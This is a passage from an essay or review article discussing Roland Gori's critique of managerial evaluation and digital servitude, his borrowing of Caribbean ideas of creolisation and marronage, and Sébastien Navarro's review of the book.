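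The chain of petty tyrants is harder to find. Fourneret points to the largest technology companies and to tracking chips the size of a grain of rice. In these examples a few organisations watch many people, while La Boétie described many people each holding someone else down. Fourneret does warn against anachronism and says he doesn't mean the companies are bloodthirsty tyrants.

He concludes, much as Gori does, that the problem is how people use the tools, not the tools themselves. One of his own examples, borrowed from the writer Matthew Crawford, counts against this. Crawford describes children using software to design a teddy bear. They choose its colours and clothes, but only from options the designers have provided. However thoughtfully the children use the software, they can't choose anything else. If that is right, Gori is too quick to decide that the technology isn't to blame, because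 some of the social use he complains of is built into it.

Desire plays a larger part in *Les nouvelles servitudes* (Chemillier, 2020), a review of a book by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt. In this account, people no longer live in the control societies Deleuze described but in societies of exposure, which change what they want. They freely subject themselves to their phones and so take part in their own surveillance, which would reduce the need for outside monitoring.

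In *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?*, the philosopher Thierry Ménissier (2021) is more exact about how this might work. He uses "algorithmic society" for both online exchanges and ordinary activities that computation assists. He counts five causes of servitude in La Boétie: Fourneret's three, credulity, and a lack of critical habits. The last gets worse when people have no common place for discussion, and it is close to Gori's complaint about speech.

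In Ménissier's account, platforms try to capture as much of their users' attention as possible and keep them comfortable, so they avoid showing people anything that would clash sharply with their opinions. People keep their legal freedoms, but in practice these become formal or minimal. Ménissier uses comfort to explain why people accept servitude, where Gori uses the death drive. The role of comfort is easier to investigate, because a platform can change what it shows and record what people do. Ménissier presents his account as a set of hypotheses, not as findings.

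Gori also sees a danger in institutions that rely on AI for advice, for instance on whom to recruit. A system introduced to give expert advice can gain authority once the institution builds it into its decisions. Recruiters may have to justify overruling the system's ranking but not following it, so in most cases they will probably follow it, even though nobody has ordered them to.

The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a former chair of the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, puts more weight on deceit. In the publisher's announcement of his book *Servitudes virtuelles* (Seuil, 2022), he says people are less constrained than they used to be but more and more deceived. The announcement describes AI techniques that manipulate data from people's private and working lives without their knowledge. It adds that ethics committees mostly produce futile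 recommendations, some about outdated fears, while neglecting real risks such as extensive tracking.

If Ganascia is right, much of this servitude isn't voluntary, since people cannot consent to what others hide from them. They would need disclosure and enforceable rules more than an account of their unconscious. La Boétie might have objected that people who lose their liberty through deceit have often misled themselves. Gori's idea of the tolerated false story falls between these two views, because others supply the story but people have their own reasons for keeping it.

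### The split habitus

Gori doesn't think people submit completely. He relies on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term *habitus*, which he defines as a practical sense that lets people adapt almost without thinking. His example is a tennis player who automatically takes up the right position on the court and follows the rules.

A person has a *split habitus* when they have learned two conflicting sets of habits. Gori told Pratiques that professionals inherit one habitus from the customs and ethics of their trade, and that management imposes another through its rules and scores. A home-care nurse may automatically sit down beside a patient because she learned that people talk more when she sits, and just as automatically look at her watch because the visit should take twelve minutes. Gori attributes her suffering to the conflict between the two, and he expects this suffering to draw people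 into future revolts.

For La Boétie, habit is what keeps people in servitude. Gori partly answers him, since in his account an older habit can make a new servitude painful. That suffering can lead to revolt, but Gori also lists suicides, resignations and burnout among its results. He doesn't explain why one nurse organises her colleagues and another resigns.

Servitude may also become easier to accept over time because, as La Boétie wrote, people never pine for what they have never known. A nurse who trained before the twelve-minute visit has two conflicting habits, but one who trained under it may have only the newer one and see nothing wrong with looking at her watch. Gori seems aware of this risk, since he ended his 2017 interview with Alexis de Tocqueville's warning that people who have given up the habit of governing themselves will struggle to choose good leaders. The revolt he expects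 therefore depends on older professionals teaching younger ones how they used to work.

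## What way out does Gori propose, and how was the book received?

Gori looks for a way out in the history of the Caribbean. Enslaved people there had lost their homes and languages, yet they made a new language and a culture that their owners had not planned. Gori takes this history mainly from two Martinican writers, the poet and philosopher Édouard Glissant and the novelist Patrick Chamoiseau. He thinks nurses, teachers and researchers can learn from it.

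### A language nobody planned

Glissant called this process *creolisation*. Gurrieri (2019), in *L'utopia del linguaggio in Édouard Glissant*, quotes his definition, in which several cultures meet in one place and produce something "totally unpredictable" from the sum of their parts. Blue and yellow paint always make green, but nobody who knew French and several West African languages could have worked out Creole in advance.

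The people whom slave traders deported to Martinique often couldn't understand one another, and Creole became their common language. It began as a language of work, which is why, as Gurrieri notes, it is rich in comparisons with concrete things. In *Poétique du divers*, Glissant places creolisation in what he calls "Neo-America", which includes the Caribbean, the Guianas and north-east Brazil. In *Écrire en relation*, a lecture at the University of Parma, Chamoiseau (2021) extends creolisation to the whole world and thinks digital technology is speeding it up.

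Chamoiseau also recalled that the poems he began writing at about twelve had no Creole in them, although it was the popular language of his island. School had taught him that French was the language that counted, and Creole dropped out of his imagination without his deciding to exclude it. Gori similarly says that modern societies prevent unwelcome knowledge without banning it.

In a passage that À contretemps quotes, Gori calls creolisation an act of creation and resistance in a society that replaces distinct cultures with standard models. He doesn't say what it would look like in a hospital. Perhaps staff and patients with different first languages would end up with words for pain that aren't on any questionnaire.

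Glissant's idea of creolisation doesn't threaten a government by itself, since a state can admire it and still pay hospitals for each procedure. An official 2007 report on Vie publique, the French state's information site, praised enslaved peoples for inventing a language with traces of every culture, and contrasted creolisation with the world's "becoming-slave".

### "Nothing is true, everything is alive"

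Gori takes this phrase from Glissant's last lecture. He told Pratiques that Glissant gave the lecture a few weeks before his death, but À contretemps dates it to April 2010, about ten months before. Gori writes "True" with a capital letter and denies that the phrase makes truth a social construction. He objects to truths presented as universal and absolute. He says political truths depend on the interests of a class, and scientific truths on the methods that produced them.

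For example, 5 per cent of a ward's patients might come back within a week and 12 per cent within a month. Both figures are correct, but a manager who treats either as the whole truth about the ward has forgotten that somebody chose the period over which returns are counted.

The second half of the phrase is harder to apply. Chamoiseau quotes it while discussing people's relation to animals, plants and the planet, and for him nothing is alive without relation. Gori uses it to criticise a civilisation that he says has given up the living for the shadow of figures. But figures can also save a patient's life, as when someone notices a falling pulse. Gori can use the phrase as a warning against worshipping measurements, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

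### Marronage by night

Marronage originally meant the flight of enslaved people from the plantations. Gori reports that Chamoiseau also finds it among those who stayed. They met in the evening, and through dance, song and speech they recovered a community that the plantation had destroyed. Chamoiseau calls them "warriors of the imaginary", and the Creole storyteller was one of them. According to Gurrieri, the storyteller lived in fear by day and spoke for the others at night, using repetitions and detours to hide his meaning from the master.

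Chamoiseau values these warriors above rebels. In Parma he explained that a rebel who replaces the coloniser's language with an ancestral one keeps the hierarchy and only changes which language is at the top, whereas a warrior wants a world in which no language dominates. Gori takes a similar position on his own discipline. He told Pratiques that he had nothing against research on cognitive behavioural therapy, psychoanalysis's great rival, and that universities should let several ways of producing truth develop because nobody knows what will be needed in the future.

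In the book, Gori writes that people "maroon" whenever they tear themselves away from "morbid rationalism". This definition is broad enough to cover both a nurse who ignores the clock to listen to a patient and a clerk who takes a long lunch. Others have also extended the word. A journal issue on marronage, coordinated by Alexandra Roch of the Université des Antilles, includes an overview of the Maroons of the Americas and an article on Martinique's 2021 carnival as part of their legacy. However, carnival-goers in Martinique have a connection to that history that most French civil servants lack.

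Gori and Chamoiseau also differ over storytelling. Gori regrets that information has displaced narrative, while Chamoiseau distrusts narrative (*récit*), which he associates with conquest and the wish to impose order on a disorderly world. He prefers what he calls a *saisie*, a partial grasp that leaves some things obscure. Both might accept the storyteller's wandering tales, but Chamoiseau would probably object to a doctor who expected every patient to produce a coherent life story.

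### The plantation as a model

Gori told Pratiques that the slave plantation is the "almost perfect" model of turning human beings into instruments, because the people enslaved there were nothing else. He also mentions *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which the rulers use women only to bear children. He uses the plantation as an extreme case that makes a weaker form of the same relation easier to see, not to claim that a nurse with targets suffers as enslaved people did. Management, he says, asks professionals to become the instruments of a power that turns human beings into instruments. A nurse who hurries a patient out of bed to meet a target is being used as an instrument and is also treating the patient as one.

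Gori also uses the plantation to argue for hope. If people whom the law treated as property could recover their humanity by singing together, then staff with contracts and free evenings should be able to do so too.

But the comparison fails because enslaved people were owned. Planters bought and sold them, and children inherited their mothers' enslavement. Gurrieri quotes a poem by Glissant about people whom traders nailed into ships, sold, hired out and bartered. A nurse can resign, join a union or take her employer to court. Her position differs from slavery in more than severity, because someone with an intolerable job and the right to leave is freer, in one important respect, than someone with a kind owner and no such right.

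The comparison also obscures the role of race. Gori borrows Achille Mbembe's phrase "the becoming-black of the world" to describe the danger that treatment once reserved for black people will spread to everyone. This lets him connect the plantation to the hospital, but it does little to explain why some people are still much more exposed to such treatment than others.

In *Comme des esclaves*, Delpierre studied illegally exploited workers in France today, in private homes, on building sites and in vineyards, whose exploiters often face no trouble from the authorities. These workers are much closer to Gori's model than professors are. Delpierre asks how they survive, resist and get out, which is close to Gori's own question, but labour inspectors would probably help them more than poetry would.

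Even Gori's argument for hope has a weakness, because he prefers warriors to rebels and the enslaved needed both. The night gatherings helped people stay human under slavery, but they didn't end it. Slavery in Martinique ended in 1848, with a decree in Paris and an uprising on the island.

### A habit instead of a programme

Gori's everyday version of marronage is the *utopian habitus*, the ability to bring out something in any situation that the prescribed protocols do not provide for. He compares it to the Situationists, the artists and theorists of the 1950s and 1960s who tried to disrupt the routines of modern life. Gori seems to want invention to become as automatic as any other habitus.

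The book defines utopia, in a passage quoted by À contretemps, as a set of mental and social dispositions that use the creative potential of language to bring about a new world. Gori thinks this is possible because words never quite fit what they refer to. For example, people can complain that a hospital ward carried out every procedure on its price list and still didn't care for its patients, because "care" means more than those procedures. That complaint gives them a reason to change the ward.

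Gori therefore rejects utopia as a story about an ideal society. Gurrieri reports that Glissant also rejected it, viewing the classical utopias of Plato and Thomas More as systems of norms, and redefined utopia as "what is missing in the world". Gori told Pratiques that nobody can draw up a utopian programme today, and that people can only try, wherever they are, to unlock meanings that others have fixed for them.

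Suppose a nurse starts ending each handover with something a patient said that day. Her colleagues like it, so the manager adds a yes/no box to the form to record whether a patient's remark was shared. Within a month, people are ticking the box without listening to anyone. This is a good reason to avoid programmes. But if nobody writes the habit down, it may disappear when the nurse leaves, and the ward next door may never hear of it.

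Gori's practical demands look more like a programme than he admits. He wants people to claim time and places to talk at work, because he thinks only speech can establish what work is worth. Someone would have to schedule that time. For a team of twenty, half an hour a week takes up ten hours of paid time, and a hospital director will ask what those hours achieve. If Gori points to lower sick leave, he is relying on an indicator again. That would be consistent with his statement that numbers should prompt discussion, but only if he let the staff argue about what the figure means.

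He also wants professionals to define the criteria for judging their work, a position he says he shares with the work psychologist Yves Clot. He told Pratiques that democracy happens in workplaces as well as in parliament, and that professionals have power in their trades that they don't use. Eight years earlier, he had wanted patients and funders to sit on the councils that evaluate professionals, but in the 2022 interview he mentions only the professionals. This is a weaker proposal, because a surgical team can sincerely think well of its work while more of its patients die than elsewhere, and it may not find out until someone compares the death rates.

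Individuals can't achieve any of this alone. EPS et Société's *Les collectifs, moyens de résister au très néo-libéral auto-entrepreneur* (2025) presents Gori's case for collectives as a way to resist a politics that fragments people and values the individual entrepreneur. It urges unions to consider why citizens seem to form collectives outside the traditional organisations. Gori told Pratiques that defending jobs is very good, but that people should also defend the ethical conditions of their trade.

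Gori says explicitly that he doesn't want to destroy digital technology, and none of these proposals requires it. The hospital could keep its database and still hold the meeting.

### Navarro's review

Sébastien Navarro had never read Gori before he reviewed the book for À contretemps in December 2023. He opens with a fight over water in a village on the Roussillon plain in southern France. About thirty market gardeners and nature lovers had formed a collective against a rich local man who controlled the irrigation canals. In early December, members cleared a stretch of canal that had been dry for months and used a plank to divert water down it. The mood reminded Navarro of the Yellow Vests' roundabouts five years earlier, and he uses Gori's term *habitus* to explain how everyone knew what to do.

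The plank is a better example of the utopian habitus than anything in Gori's interview, but it fits awkwardly with his remedy, which centres on speech. Navarro, his reviewer, was happiest among people who were shovelling leaves and barely needed to talk, and says that words had become useless by then.

Navarro still most admires the book's defence of language and imagination. He agrees with Gori that technocrats and communications professionals have confiscated language and made it lifeless, and that no language can fully describe reality. He likes that Gori is hard to place ideologically, and he welcomes a passage that bases human identity more on belonging to the living world, including bacteria, than on nation, race or gender. Glissant and Chamoiseau also distrust fixed identities, but the passage fits awkwardly with the plantation, where race determined who could be owned.

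Navarro has doubts about Gori's tactics. The book recommends popular education, "revolutionary permaculture", "semiological" guerrilla warfare, lobbying the powerful, and professionals taking back control of their trades. Navarro calls the lobbying "very debatable" but doesn't explain why. Presumably he thinks powerful people won't give up arrangements that serve them. But Gori told Pratiques that the new evaluation came with decrees, laws and regulations. Staff on a ward can work around these rules but can't repeal them, so changing them will eventually require talking to ministers.

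Navarro also finds it rather naive of Gori to hope that people can "poison" digital technology by turning it into words of love and bottles thrown into the sea. Gori would probably reply that other uses are possible, since he blames the way people use technology, not the technology itself. They are possible, but changing the message leaves the tracking in place. Dating apps carry words of love and still record who sent them, when and to whom, and Gori's own account of the control society is mostly about this tracking.

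Navarro is also wary of the book's faith in mixing the sciences with the humanities, though he partly eases his own doubts by recalling Leonardo, Newton and Rabelais. Gori has a good answer to this concern. He told Pratiques that research needs the freedom to imagine something unforeseen, but that validating it afterwards with controlled, reproducible experiments is "indispensable".

Gori is less careful with quantum physics. According to Navarro, he uses it in the book to declare "classical determinism" out of date and to recommend acting in "multiverses". But the behaviour of particles has no bearing on whether a nurse can defy her manager. Gori has criticised others for decades for claiming more for a science than it can prove, and the same criticism applies to him here. An academic reviewer in *Notes de lecture* had already described his 2013 book on freedom and happiness as a global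 analysis with only a few examples from psychiatry, the field he knows well.

À contretemps and Pratiques were friendly to Gori, so they are poor guides to how a hospital director or a neuroscientist would react to the book. Navarro calls Gori an ally. Pratiques calls itself a journal of "utopian medicine", and Gori praised it for restoring the right to utopia.

Gori's talks have reached many more people. He told Pratiques that a video of his lecture on impostors at the Nantes medical school had 1.7 million views, and that his joke about the shepherd had even more. These are his own figures, and they measure the audience for his talks, not for the book. He attributed the lecture's success to people recognising their own experience at work, which is plausible, though view counts can't confirm it.
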